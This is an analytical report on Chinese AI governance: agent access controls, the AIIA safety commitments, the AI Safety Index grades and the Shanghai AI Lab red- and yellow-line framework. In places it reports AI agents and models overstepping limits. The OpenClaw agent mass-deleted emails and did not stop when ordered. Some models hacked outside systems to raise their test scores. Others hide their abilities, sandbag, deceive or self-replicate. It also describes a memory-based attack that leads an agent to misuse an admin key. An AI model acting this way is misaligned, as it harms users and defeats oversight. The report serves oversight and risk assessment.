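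TC260 wants each agent to have a unique identity. On the retailer's servers, every command from the coding agent should appear under the agent's own account, not the account of the engineer who started it. Otherwise, nobody investigating an outage could tell which of them had acted. Fu Shan of CAICT argues in Science and Technology Daily's *当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* (2026) that it is hard to set separate limits for an agent if the system cannot distinguish it from the user it acts for.

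Under **least privilege**, the operator gives the agent only the permissions it needs. An agent that repairs the checkout page needs access to that page's code, but not to the payroll. Permissions can also leak through an agent's memory, which TC260 lists as a separate risk. In the Mondaq lawyers' example, an administrator's agent remembers a server key, and an ordinary user then persuades the agent to use the key to create an unauthorised account. For agents that delegate work to other agents, the 虎嗅网 commentary proposes that a subordinate agent should never have more permissions than the agent that called it, and that permissions should expire when the task ends.

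**Human approval.** A person must approve high-risk operations, and how reliable this safeguard is depends on where the operator enforces it. In February 2026, an executive connected the agent OpenClaw to a personal mailbox and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. According to Science and Technology Daily, the agent lost this instruction when it compressed its working context during a long task, and began deleting emails in bulk. It did not respond promptly to repeated orders to stop, so the executive had to shut down the computer. An approval step in the mail system would still have applied after the agent lost the instruction.

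The retailer would also have to decide which operations count as high-risk. The Mondaq lawyers suggest payments, deletions, bulk exports, external transmissions and changes of permission. For the coding agent, it would make sense to include any deployment that reaches all servers at once. A longer list is not always safer, since engineers who receive hundreds of approval requests a day may approve them without reading them. The lawyers recommend regular audits of whether human approval works.

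**Logging.** The evidence for this step is weaker. OhmyNews's account of appendix 2 does not mention logs, and CCTV reports only that the framework as a whole promotes traceability. Developers should not cite the appendix as a logging standard without quoting the relevant clause. They still have good reason to keep logs. The Mondaq lawyers warn that a company may be at a disadvantage in a dispute if it cannot prove where an operation came from and who authorised it.

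When the operator retires an agent, it must revoke the agent's passwords and access keys and shut down any remaining processes. Otherwise, a scheduled job that the agent created could still run every night, and an attacker could use a forgotten key to enter the servers. These steps are easy to neglect because a retired agent seems inactive.

### What an outsider could check

Most of these steps leave evidence that an independent assessor could examine if the developer and the retailer grant access. The Xinhuanet and CAICT guide lists suitable methods for assistant agents, including document review, configuration checks and penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with the owner's permission. The table applies such methods to the coding agent.

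| Step | A check an outsider could make | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Match commands on the servers to the agent's account | Whether engineers sometimes lend the agent their own accounts |
| Least privilege | Inspect its permissions and try a forbidden operation | Whether it could gain access by an untested route |
| Human approval | Request a high-risk operation on a copy of the system | Whether approvers read what they approve |
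| Logging | Compare the agent's log with the servers' own records | Whether anyone could alter both |
| Retirement | Try the old credentials and look for running processes | Whether copies of the credentials exist elsewhere |

Retirement is probably the easiest of the five steps to verify, because a tester can try an old key and see whether it still opens the server. Human approval is the hardest, because a careless approver would also leave a perfect record of approvals. The public could not check any of the steps from the company's website.

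The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has set out ten tenets for agent identity that overlap heavily with these controls. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have its own accountable identity and only minimal, temporary and revocable access, and humans should step in when the stakes rise. NIST explicitly asks for a tamper-evident log that the agent cannot alter. It also admits that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, so it would be unfair to treat every gap as negligence, though an assessor can reasonably expect a developer to have the basic controls.

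### The policy, the identity guidance and the draft standard

Three official projects surround the appendix, but none of them is yet a binding standard for agents.

On 8 May 2026, CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued their policy, 《智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见》, or "implementation opinions" on the use and development of agents. The Standard describes it as rules that impose requirements on developers, while the Mondaq lawyers call it a policy document that shows where regulation is heading. The lawyers' description is safer to use in an assessment, because opinions of this kind do not have the rank of a law or an administrative measure.

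According to 虎嗅网, the ministries want to explore registration platforms for agents, digital identities and declarations of what an agent can do. They are stricter about authority, stating that an agent must not act beyond what its user has authorised. The Standard reports that users should also know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say. In the coding example, the "user" could be the engineer who typed the request or the retailer that owns the servers. The sensible reading is that the engineer can pass on only the authority the retailer has given them.

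OhmyNews interprets version 3.0 as extending GB/Z 185-2026, the advisory document on agent identity, to the rest of an agent's lifecycle. A developer that follows GB/Z 185-2026 would have useful evidence for the identity step, but would still need to show that it limits permissions and obtains approvals.

The mandatory national standard on agent safety would carry much more weight. Drafting had begun as of mid-September 2026, according to The Standard, which gave no date for a public draft or for entry into force. Chinese standards normally go through public comment, technical review and approval before they take effect. For now, a developer cannot claim to comply with the agent safety standard or be faulted by an assessor for breaching it.

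In the meantime, industry groups are writing their own rules. At a conference in September, the Cyber Security Association of China launched work on two group standards, which are voluntary standards issued by an industry body. One covers agent identity and authorisation, and the other covers safety while an agent is running. Under the first, an agent would receive permissions for a particular task and lose them when the task ends, Science and Technology Daily reports. Ant Group is leading the drafting with research institutes, telecoms operators and other internet companies. It has an interest in what the standards require, because it released a commercial identity service for agents at the same conference.

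The law still applies to the coding agent even though there is no binding standard for agents. According to the Mondaq lawyers, if the agent installed malicious code on the retailer's servers, the companies involved could be required to handle the incident and report a data leak, and could face claims for breach of contract and damages.

### Dangerous capabilities before deployment

Grading by use and scale can underrate the risk of a powerful model that has not been released. Suppose the company behind the coding agent trains a far more capable model and keeps it in the laboratory. Two of the three factors would point to a low grade because the model has no customers and no commercial application, even though it might be able to hack into a bank. Similarly, OhmyNews says that American debate centres on how powerful a model is, while China regulates what AI does.

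TC260's own evidence strengthens the objection. Some models broke into outside systems to raise their scores while developers were still testing them, so a grade assigned only once the models had customers would have come too late.

A company can assess a model's level of intelligence before it has any customers, and TC260 does not say in principle 1.2 that a small scale cancels out a high level of intelligence. Other parts of the framework also apply before release. The inherent risks include models that hide their real abilities, section 5.1 contains guidelines for developing models, and in principle 1.1 TC260 calls for timely action on risks to human survival and development. A company that lets its new model write internal software or run tests with network access is already using it, and could grade that use as an application scenario.

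This reply works better for a general-purpose model than for a specialised one. A model trained only on biology might score poorly on any general measure of intelligence and still give dangerous help with a pathogen. Principle 1.2 of the TC260 framework also doesn't specify a test result that would move a model to a higher grade or stop its release. An assessor making that decision needs a framework that grades by capability, as the Shanghai framework does with its red lines.

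## What companies promised in the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024, and what followed

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed six AI safety commitments launched by the industry alliance AIIA. Unlike the TC260 framework, which advises companies, these are promises that companies made themselves. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called them the strongest collective position Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety, but noted that they had no binding enforcement. Concordia AI observed in its review of 2024 that they also had no timetable.

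In July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of universities, laboratories and state-affiliated think tanks, launched a revision of the commitments, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). An assessor should cite the revision as the current text, but the December version is the one the first 17 companies are known to have signed.

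### The six commitments

Commitment I of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) requires signatories to put a leader in charge of AI safety and set up a specialised team to assess risks. They must also manage risk throughout development and deployment, take "appropriate" measures when they open-source a model, and define "realistic" risk baselines. An outsider with access to a company could check that the leader and team exist, but the Alliance does not specify whether the leader can stop a release. Each company also sets its own baseline, and the Chinese phrase translated as "realistic", 符合实际需求, means roughly "in line with actual needs", which could include commercial needs.

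In Commitment II, signatories promise to have red-teaming experts attack a model to find its weaknesses before each release or update. For large models, they give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could therefore test whether its model gives sound medical advice without testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen. AIIA sets no pass mark and does not specify what a company must do if a model fails.

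Commitment III, on data, is more concrete. The signatory must have measures to detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, restrict access to it, and prevent the model from leaking trade secrets or private information. An auditor could examine most of this, although AIIA names no encryption standard. The commitment also does not mention model weights, which a thief could use to run the model without any of the developer's controls. A company might count weights as trade secrets, but it could also read the clause on trade secrets as covering only its customers' data.

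For infrastructure, Commitment IV requires monitoring of hardware and software, regular penetration tests and a procedure for responding to incidents. The procedure must assign responsibilities and lead to improvements. AIIA does not say how often the tests must take place, and signatories do not promise to tell a regulator, their customers or the public about an incident.

In Commitment V, on transparency, companies promise to disclose their safety governance measures, describe a model's capabilities and limits, and inform the public of potential risks. They may do this through model documentation or service agreements, so a warning in the terms of service might be enough. They do not promise to publish test results.

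Commitment VI is to advance safety research and share the findings. The research should assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as agents and embodied AI. This is the closest AIIA comes to addressing loss of control, but companies promise only to study the problem, so a company that published research on runaway agents could still release such an agent without breaking the commitment.

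### Who signed

The English copy in the AGORA database uses the companies' registered names, some of them badly translated. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu", so a search for "DeepSeek" or "MiniMax" will miss them.

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Volcano Engine (ByteDance) |
| Developers of large language models | 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.AI) |
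| Older AI and security companies | 360, Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime |
| Telecoms operators | China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary |
| Joined by July 2025 | Honor, Qi An-Xin, Sangfor, Vivo, ZTE |

The five later names come from Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on that year's World AI Conference, and bring the total to 22. The model developers Moonshot and StepFun are not among them. An assessor should also check which legal entity signed. ByteDance is on the list only through its subsidiary Volcano Engine, and AIIA does not say whether a subsidiary's promise covers models developed elsewhere in the group.

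### Compared with the Seoul commitments

Seven months earlier, 16 companies had agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of a "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety" in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). By early 2025, Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories.

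| Subject | AIIA, December 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | None named; "uncontrollable elements" comes closest | The main subject, but with no list of specific risks |
| Thresholds | "Realistic" baselines, with no stated consequence | Levels of intolerable risk, with reasons and examples |
| Promise to stop | None | No development or deployment if mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds |
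| Published framework | Disclosure of governance measures, with no set format or date | A safety framework due by the Paris summit in February 2025 |
| Outside testing | Red-teaming experts, who could be employees | External red-teaming; results from independent evaluators considered "as appropriate" |

The AIIA and Seoul commitments differ most in what they require after a bad test result. A Seoul signatory promises to set a threshold for each severe risk, assess how close the model is to it, apply mitigations and proceed only if the remaining risk stays below it. AIIA's signatories promise to test their models but not to take any of the later steps. If a red team found that a model could help build a weapon, the company would have kept Commitment II by running the test, whatever it did next.

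Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, gives more weight to the similarities. Both groups promise red-teaming, transparency about capabilities and limitations, and internal structures for safety. Because some of the language is identical, Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. If so, the two texts are not independent sources for the practices they share. Singer also describes the red-teaming in both texts as a search for severe threats, but only the Seoul signatories explicitly promise that.

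China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical and calls the Chinese pledge a "perfect example of this imagined convergence" with Western safety concerns. The criticism seems right about thresholds and stopping, but it is less convincing about ordinary safety management, where the overlap is real and the AIIA pledge is sometimes more detailed. Singer notes that the Chinese companies accepted fuller requirements on data and infrastructure security and a specific line on open-source models. Singer also suggests that the pledge may lack red lines because they looked too restrictive while the government was relying on AI for economic growth.

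The Seoul text also has weaknesses. Each company chooses its own thresholds and must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks, but it need not involve them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Western signatories Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. A Chinese developer could fairly object if an assessor judged its conduct against the Seoul wording but its competitors' conduct against their current policies.

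Seoul signatories had to produce a specific document by a set date, so anyone can check whether they did. Z.AI's safety framework was due by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute found no public framework from the company when it gathered evidence for its winter 2025 edition, and reported the same in July 2026. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) states that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and describes compliance elsewhere as patchy.

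### What CAICT collected and published

CAICT followed up by asking signatories to send details of their implementation by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluation. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also encouraged companies to share how they evaluated risk, and referred to two company safety frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. AIIA had not required companies to publish frameworks of this kind.

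In July 2025 CAICT and AIIA opened a website with brief summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the six commitments. Concordia AI found them "relatively generic", with no detailed insight into individual companies. The summaries describe what some signatories reported doing, but they lack the detail needed to compare DeepSeek's safety team with Alibaba's or to identify the datasets either company used.

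There is no sign that anyone independent checked the answers. CAICT, which also serves as AIIA's secretariat, received them and chose what to summarise, so it was reporting on its own project. In its announcement of the revised commitments that July, reproduced with the CnAISDA text, CAICT listed "disclosure actions" and "testing and verification" (测试验证) as ways it would work with the signatories next. An assessor can cite the 43 practices as a record of what Chinese companies reported to CAICT, but not as evidence that a given company follows them.

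By January 2026 CAICT was promoting a separate "industry practice framework" for AI safety governance. It wrote in the preface to its report that industry urgently needed a comprehensive, systematic framework for action, so it evidently did not think the commitments had met that need.

Even so, the commitments may matter for future regulation. Singer points out that AIIA working groups drew up recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, which became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the same happens again, regulators could easily write some parts of the six commitments into rules, such as encryption, penetration tests and a named safety leader, but they would first need to define "realistic" baselines.

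### The revision of July 2025

CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the launch of the revised commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state think tank. The first five commitments stayed the same in substance. A new seventh commitment covers public education and training, as well as international cooperation, including the exchange of experience in identifying and reducing risks.

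The change to Commitment VI matters more for frontier AI. Signatories now promise to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and to prevent such abuse in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI notes that the drafters did not define these risks and dropped the references to agents and embodied AI. The newest text also omits "uncontrollable elements", the only wording in the December version close to loss of control. It has more on misuse than that version, but still has no threshold or promise to stop.

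Speaking at the same session, Yu, the head of CAICT, was more specific and warned that advanced AI could be misused in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This shows that he is concerned about such risks, but a developer cannot cite his speech as something the signatories agreed to.

The July 2025 text appears to be the latest. Chinese institutions often save such announcements for the annual conference, so an assessor should ask CAICT about any 2026 revision before citing the text as current.

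### Whether companies stalled on a second round

AI Frontiers treats the July 2025 text as a second round of commitments and writes that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from it. If so, this would be a worrying sign, because a company that had signed general promises held back from commitments on frontier risks.

According to the opposing account, the document was AIIA's plan for follow-up work, not a second round of commitments to sign. DeepSeek and other large companies had also just disclosed how they were implementing the original commitments, seven months after signing them.

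The two sides may be describing different documents. The text launched in Shanghai is more than a work plan, because it contains seven promises, one of them new. But its preamble presents it as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, and it lists no companies as signatories. The founding members that Concordia AI lists are all universities, laboratories and think tanks, so DeepSeek's absence from the launch is weak evidence that it refused anything.

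Concordia AI also describes the five new companies as joining the original 17, which suggests that CAICT still counted DeepSeek as a signatory. It is unclear whether the original companies accepted the new wording or CAICT carried their names over. A dated list of the companies that agreed to the revised Commitment VI and the new Commitment VII would settle this.

The defence of the companies is also overstated. Contributing to 43 generic summaries discloses little, because outsiders cannot tell from them what DeepSeek contributed. The fairest conclusion is that nobody has shown either that DeepSeek backed out of its commitments or that it has publicly accounted for keeping them.

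### Published test results

An October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those models had results published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). All the developers except Moonshot and StepFun had signed the December 2024 commitments, directly or through a subsidiary.

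Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the researchers looked for a number or a substantive finding on harmful output, attacks on guardrails, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count a general statement that the company had tested the model. They also did not count a main model's result towards its smaller versions, so a developer that released one well-tested model in eight sizes could score one out of eight.

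The 3.6% figure is not a rate of compliance with the commitments, because many of the releases may predate them and signatories never promised to publish results. SemiAnalysis warned that a missing result does not prove that no test was done, and that its figures for each company are not a safety ranking. DeepSeek, for instance, states in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests. The count does show how little an outside assessor can verify. To find out whether DeepSeek tested a particular model before release, as Commitment II requires, an assessor will usually have to ask the company.

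### How the AI Safety Index rates the Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the newest edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies, and all three Chinese ones did poorly.

| | Z.AI | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Highest grade of any company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |
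| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

Since the winter 2025 edition, Z.AI had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba stayed at D-. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, so low grades are not limited to Chinese companies. Z.AI and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, which the institute judges partly from the models' results on test suites.

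The Future of Life Institute based the grades on evidence for 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a 35-question survey sent to each company. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get the overall grade. A company's rank can therefore depend on the reviewers' priorities, and the gap of 0.01 between Z.AI and Alibaba is not meaningful.

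Z.AI answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it cannot verify what companies report. An F for risk assessment might mean that DeepSeek ran no serious tests for dangerous capabilities, or that it ran them and published nothing.

The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese laws, standards and policy guidance for each area, so that they would not judge companies working under Chinese rules only by Western habits of voluntary publication. One reviewer, Yi Zeng, leads a safety institute in Beijing, so he knows the Chinese field well. But AI Frontiers also lists him among the leaders of CnAISDA, the body that launched the revised commitments.

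The allowance could also make the companies' grades too high. The institute writes that the ratings of all three largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment rather than their own leadership on safety. An assessor who wants to know what Alibaba does beyond its legal duties might consider even its D- too high.

In other ways the index may understate what Chinese companies do. Its indicators for voluntary cooperation include the Seoul commitments, the EU's code of practice and the G7's reporting process, but not the AIIA commitments. In its account of the method, the institute says it used the same search protocols for every company and does not mention separate searches in Chinese. A safety policy only on a company's Chinese website would be easier to miss than one in English. Before relying on a low grade, an assessor should search for the company's policies and model documentation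 in Chinese, then ask the company for whatever is missing.

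## How the Shanghai AI Laboratory framework sets limits and decides on release

The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is built around deciding when test results should delay or stop the launch of a powerful model. Neither TC260's grading principles nor the companies' commitments provide a rule for this decision. The framework defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early-warning indicators. A developer places its model in a green, yellow or red zone, and the zone determines how the developer may release it.

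Version 2.0 of the framework, published in July 2026, is the text to cite. Most public commentary on the method is older and describes version 1.0. That commentary is a fair guide to the structure, but a developer should take the exact wording of any limit from version 2.0.

### The six stages

According to AI45Lab's *Publications*, a catalogue of the laboratory's safety research, the framework covers risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance.

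To identify risks, the developer lists the ways its model could cause severe harm. AI45Lab's web page *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which has the same name as the framework, describes four domains and gives a source of threat for each. The table gives examples.

| Domain | Source of the threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious people outside the company | A criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's network |
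| Loss of control | The model's tendency to undermine control | A model copies itself to a server its operators cannot reach |
| Accident | An operator's error or the model's misjudgement | One wrong command causes failures across a power grid |
| Systemic | A mismatch between the technology and existing institutions | Firms automate a type of work faster than training and welfare systems can adapt |

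Loss of control can be active, when a model undermines human control, or passive, when people gradually give up oversight. The passive kind is harder to catch because each step may look reasonable. The misuse domain covers only external actors, so it misses an employee who abuses access to an unreleased model. A careful developer would add that case to its list. By the end of this stage, the developer should have written scenarios that identify who could cause the harm, how, and to whom.

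**Thresholds.** The developer then adopts red and yellow lines for the risks it has listed. The framework puts *thresholds* before *analysis*, which is sensible because a company that sees its test results first may be tempted to set the limit just above them. The survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) instead treats risk acceptance as part of evaluation, after analysis. The Shanghai order offers more protection, but only if the developer records when it adopted each line.

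**Analysis.** The developer gathers evidence about what the model can do and in what circumstances. AI45Lab recommends red-teaming, test suites and quantitative measures, including under adversarial conditions, and scales for severity and likelihood. The developer should then produce a report that identifies the exact model tested, the tools it had and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities.

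Comparing the evidence with the framework's lines during evaluation places the model in a zone for each risk. A model can be green for cyber offence and yellow for persuasion, so a single colour would hide the risk that needs attention. An assessor should expect a dated decision with reasons for each zone.

To mitigate risk, the developer adds or strengthens safeguards where the zone requires them. It should then repeat the relevant tests with the safeguards in place, because a safeguard that works on ordinary requests may fail against someone determined to get around it.

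For governance, someone must have the authority to make these decisions and to reopen them later. AI45Lab calls for periodic re-evaluation and tracking the main risks over time. The developer should be able to show who approved a release, who could have stopped it and when the next evaluation is due.

### Environment, threat source and capability

In the first of the laboratory's technical reports, Chen and colleagues base their analysis on a method from version 1.0 of the framework. The method has three parts. The deployment environment (E) is where and how people use the model, including the tools it can reach. The threat source (T) is the person, fault or tendency that could start the harm. The enabling capability (C) is what the model can do to bring the harm about.

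A model that can find software flaws poses little danger on an isolated computer used by a trusted engineer. If the company connects the same model to the internet and opens it to the public, the deployment environment (E) and threat source (T) change, although the enabling capability (C) stays the same. Assessing the risk therefore requires a description of the planned release as well as a score on a cyber test.

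This method is also easier to apply to unreleased models than TC260's factors are, because it counts the company's own research network as a deployment environment. A model that can reach outside systems from that network poses a risk even before release.

The method's weakness is that a developer could make a dangerous model look safe by describing a favourable environment. The developer might assume that only verified customers will have access, even though a thief could steal the weights and run the model anywhere. An assessor should ask for a second analysis that assumes the main safeguards have failed.

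In loss-of-control scenarios, the model is the source of the threat and also has the capability to carry it out. AI45Lab therefore lists tests of both the capability and the propensity for self-replication. A model that can copy itself may never do so, but evidence about its propensity is less reliable if it can detect that it is being tested.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists societal resilience (R) alongside E, T and C. The term usually refers to how well a society can withstand or recover from harm, for instance by fixing vulnerable software quickly. Because this is a companion text for open-weight models and has a different purpose, it does not establish that version 2.0 of the main framework also includes R. A developer would need to quote the relevant clause of version 2.0 before attributing a four-part analysis to it.

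### How the red and yellow lines work

Version 1.0 has red and yellow lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is a sign that the model is getting close to making that outcome possible.

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a position paper that sets out the thinking behind the lines, explains that models below the yellow line need only basic testing and evaluation, while those above it need more rigorous assurance and stricter safety protocols. The yellow line therefore also saves effort, because developers can reserve the most demanding work for the models that need it.

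When a red line is written as an outcome, the sensible reading is that a model crosses it once there is good evidence that the model would make that outcome possible. If the line were crossed only after the harm had occurred, it would be useless for a release decision. The developer therefore has to explain how its test results support a prediction about real-world outcomes. The table compares the tests that AI45Lab lists with the questions those tests leave unanswered.

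| Area | What the laboratory tests | What a result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking puzzles known as capture-the-flag exercises, and autonomous attacks | Whether the model could defeat a defended network whose staff respond |
| Biological threats | Hazardous knowledge and reasoning; finding faults in laboratory protocols | Whether a person with the model's help could carry out the physical work |
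| Large-scale persuasion | Shifts in human or model opinion through dialogue | Whether the effect lasts, and whether it works on a whole population |
| Loss of control | Dishonesty under pressure, deliberate underperformance, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication | Whether the behaviour would occur outside a test, and whether people could stop it |

The gap is probably widest for persuasion. A model could change the minds of most people it talks to in an experiment and still have little effect on an election, where voters hear from many other sources. A modest effect per conversation could also matter a great deal if a campaign used the model in ten million conversations. A developer can't judge scale from a measure of persuasion in dialogue without also estimating how many people the model would reach.

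The tests also cover the four risk domains unevenly. None of AI45Lab's seven test areas is about accidents in critical infrastructure, and the closest to a systemic risk is collusion and fraud among several AI agents. A developer whose model passed all seven would have much better evidence about misuse and loss of control than about the other two domains.

The red lines therefore describe outcomes, and the measurable levels have to come from the yellow lines or the tests. A developer that claims to be below a line should quote that line from version 2.0's threshold table for the area, then state the test and the score that it would count as crossing the line. A paraphrase such as "the model must not assist cyberattacks" could forbid help that the drafters would accept, or omit a condition that matters.

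The science does not settle where the lines should be either. *Towards AI-45° Law* calls for a scientific consensus on both the risks and the boundaries, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds a notable lack of stable consensus because the technology changes so quickly. For now, the lines mostly reflect the judgement of their drafters, which is a reason to ask for their evidence. But waiting for full agreement would leave developers with no limits.

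### What each zone requires

The yellow line separates the green zone from the yellow zone, and the red line separates the yellow zone from the red zone. Chen and colleagues summarise the consequences as follows.

| Zone | What it means | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable risk | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | The model has crossed an early-warning line | Strengthened mitigations and controlled deployment |
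| Red | The risk is intolerable | Suspension of development, deployment or both |

Green clears a model only provisionally, because the developer must keep monitoring it. Yellow allows only controlled release, which could mean anything from access for a few vetted laboratories to access for every paying customer who accepts some terms. An assessor should ask who can use the model, how the developer checks users' identities and what would make the developer withdraw access.

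The framework is most ambiguous about the red zone, where it calls for suspending "development and/or deployment". A developer could cancel a launch, continue training and claim to have complied. Stopping deployment might be enough for a biological risk that depends on public access, but a model that breaks out of its test environment is a danger inside the company, and further training could increase that danger. Developers should decide in advance which red lines require them to stop training as well as release.

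The evidence does not always place a model clearly in one zone. In their 2025 report, Chen and colleagues could not rule out that most of the tested models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. A cautious developer would apply yellow-zone safeguards while it tested further, because treating an uncertain result as green would reward it for testing less.

### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

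Suppose a company wants to sell a model online, with tools that can run code and reach the internet. The company considers a moderately skilled criminal gang that wants to cut a city's power supply. The environment is a public service with network access, the threat source is the gang, and the enabling capability is breaking into a network and moving through it without expert help.

Also suppose the company uses two lines, invented for this example. The model crosses the red line if it would enable such a gang to disrupt a large population's electricity supply. It crosses the yellow line if it can complete an intrusion into a realistic copy of an electricity company's office network without expert help.

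Testers build an isolated copy of the network and run the model 20 times. The model breaks into the office network in six runs but never reaches the equipment that controls the supply. The six successes cross the yellow line, so the company places the model in the yellow zone for cyber offence and cannot release it in the routine way.

The 20 failures to reach the control equipment are weaker evidence about the red line than they look. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all 20 independent attempts about two times in three. A gang that made 100 such attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The company should run more tests and study how close the failed attempts came.

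The company could restrict the network tools to verified security firms, block intrusion requests from everyone else and watch for users who split an attack into harmless-looking steps. It would also need to protect the weights from theft. Testers should then try to recover the blocked abilities by attacking the protected service.

If the safeguards hold, the company could justify a controlled release. It should not relabel the model green, because the model still has the ability to break into the office network. The clearest record would give the model's zone before safeguards, its zone after them and the conditions under which the second zone remains valid. Chen and colleagues describe some risks as manageable "under current deployment conditions", which ties their conclusion to a particular setting. If the company later gave all customers the network tools, it would have to repeat the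 analysis.

If the model had instead reached the control equipment in several realistic runs and could have cut the supply, the company would have strong evidence that the model had crossed the red line. The company would then have to suspend the launch, even if it promised to add better monitoring afterwards.

### Who decides that a line is crossed

AI45Lab says the method's severity and likelihood scales help "teams" assess and prioritise risks consistently. It does not name a regulator or independent panel that must approve the result. A developer using the method would therefore normally judge its own model and have a financial interest in a favourable answer.

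Shanghai AI Laboratory's technical reports show another arrangement, in which a research institute tests other developers' models and assigns the zones, so the developers do not directly control the result. However, the laboratory helped write the limits, so it would be applying its own standard, and it cannot stop another company's release.

Outside testers may also lack access to the evidence they need. A developer can test a model without its safeguards and examine internal logs, while an outsider may see only the public service. The outsider could mistake a dangerous model with strong safeguards for a weak one, or miss controls that the developer applies to particular customers.

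A workable arrangement would divide the release decision. The developer would supply the model and its internal evidence, an independent tester would judge whether the results exceed the framework's limit, and a named executive would have to stop the release if they did. Any disagreement would be recorded before the launch. This arrangement is a suggestion for applying the framework, so an assessor should not fault a developer for not following it.

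### The AI-45° law

Chen and colleagues describe SafeWork, the laboratory's main safety research brand, as based on the "AI-45° Law", the principle that capability and safety should develop together. The name comes from a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, where equal progress on both would follow a 45-degree line.

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, presented the idea at the World AI Conference in July 2024. He accepted short-term departures from the line but said that AI, which he believed was then below it, should not stay there for long. He said AI should not stay above the line for long either, because that would hold back technology and industry. The "law" is therefore a recommendation about how AI should develop, not a finding that safety keeps pace.

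The main difficulty with the 45-degree line is measurement. If a developer doubles its model's score on a programming test and halves the success rate of attacks on its guardrails, nobody can say whether these are equal amounts of progress, because they have no common unit. An assessor cannot use 45 degrees as a pass mark, since changing the scale of either axis would change the angle.

The principle can still affect budgets and research priorities. A laboratory that takes it seriously would fund safety work alongside each increase in capability, and would hesitate to train a much stronger model without updating its safeguards. Unlike the principle, the red lines set a point at which the developer must stop, even if its spending on safety has kept pace.

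### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

AI45Lab posted a version history before version 2.0 came out. Its last entry, "F1.5", is the risk report by Liu and colleagues, which covers newer models and test suites and is not a version of the framework.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is a separate product with a similar name to the framework. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 and later reported that several models had crossed a "key threshold" there. The platform tracks models' risks, and its thresholds are not necessarily the framework's yellow or red lines. Sina's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) reports that a forum in Shanghai released five AI safety outputs on the same day, but it does not name the framework among them, so it cannot support a precise release date for the framework's version 2.0.

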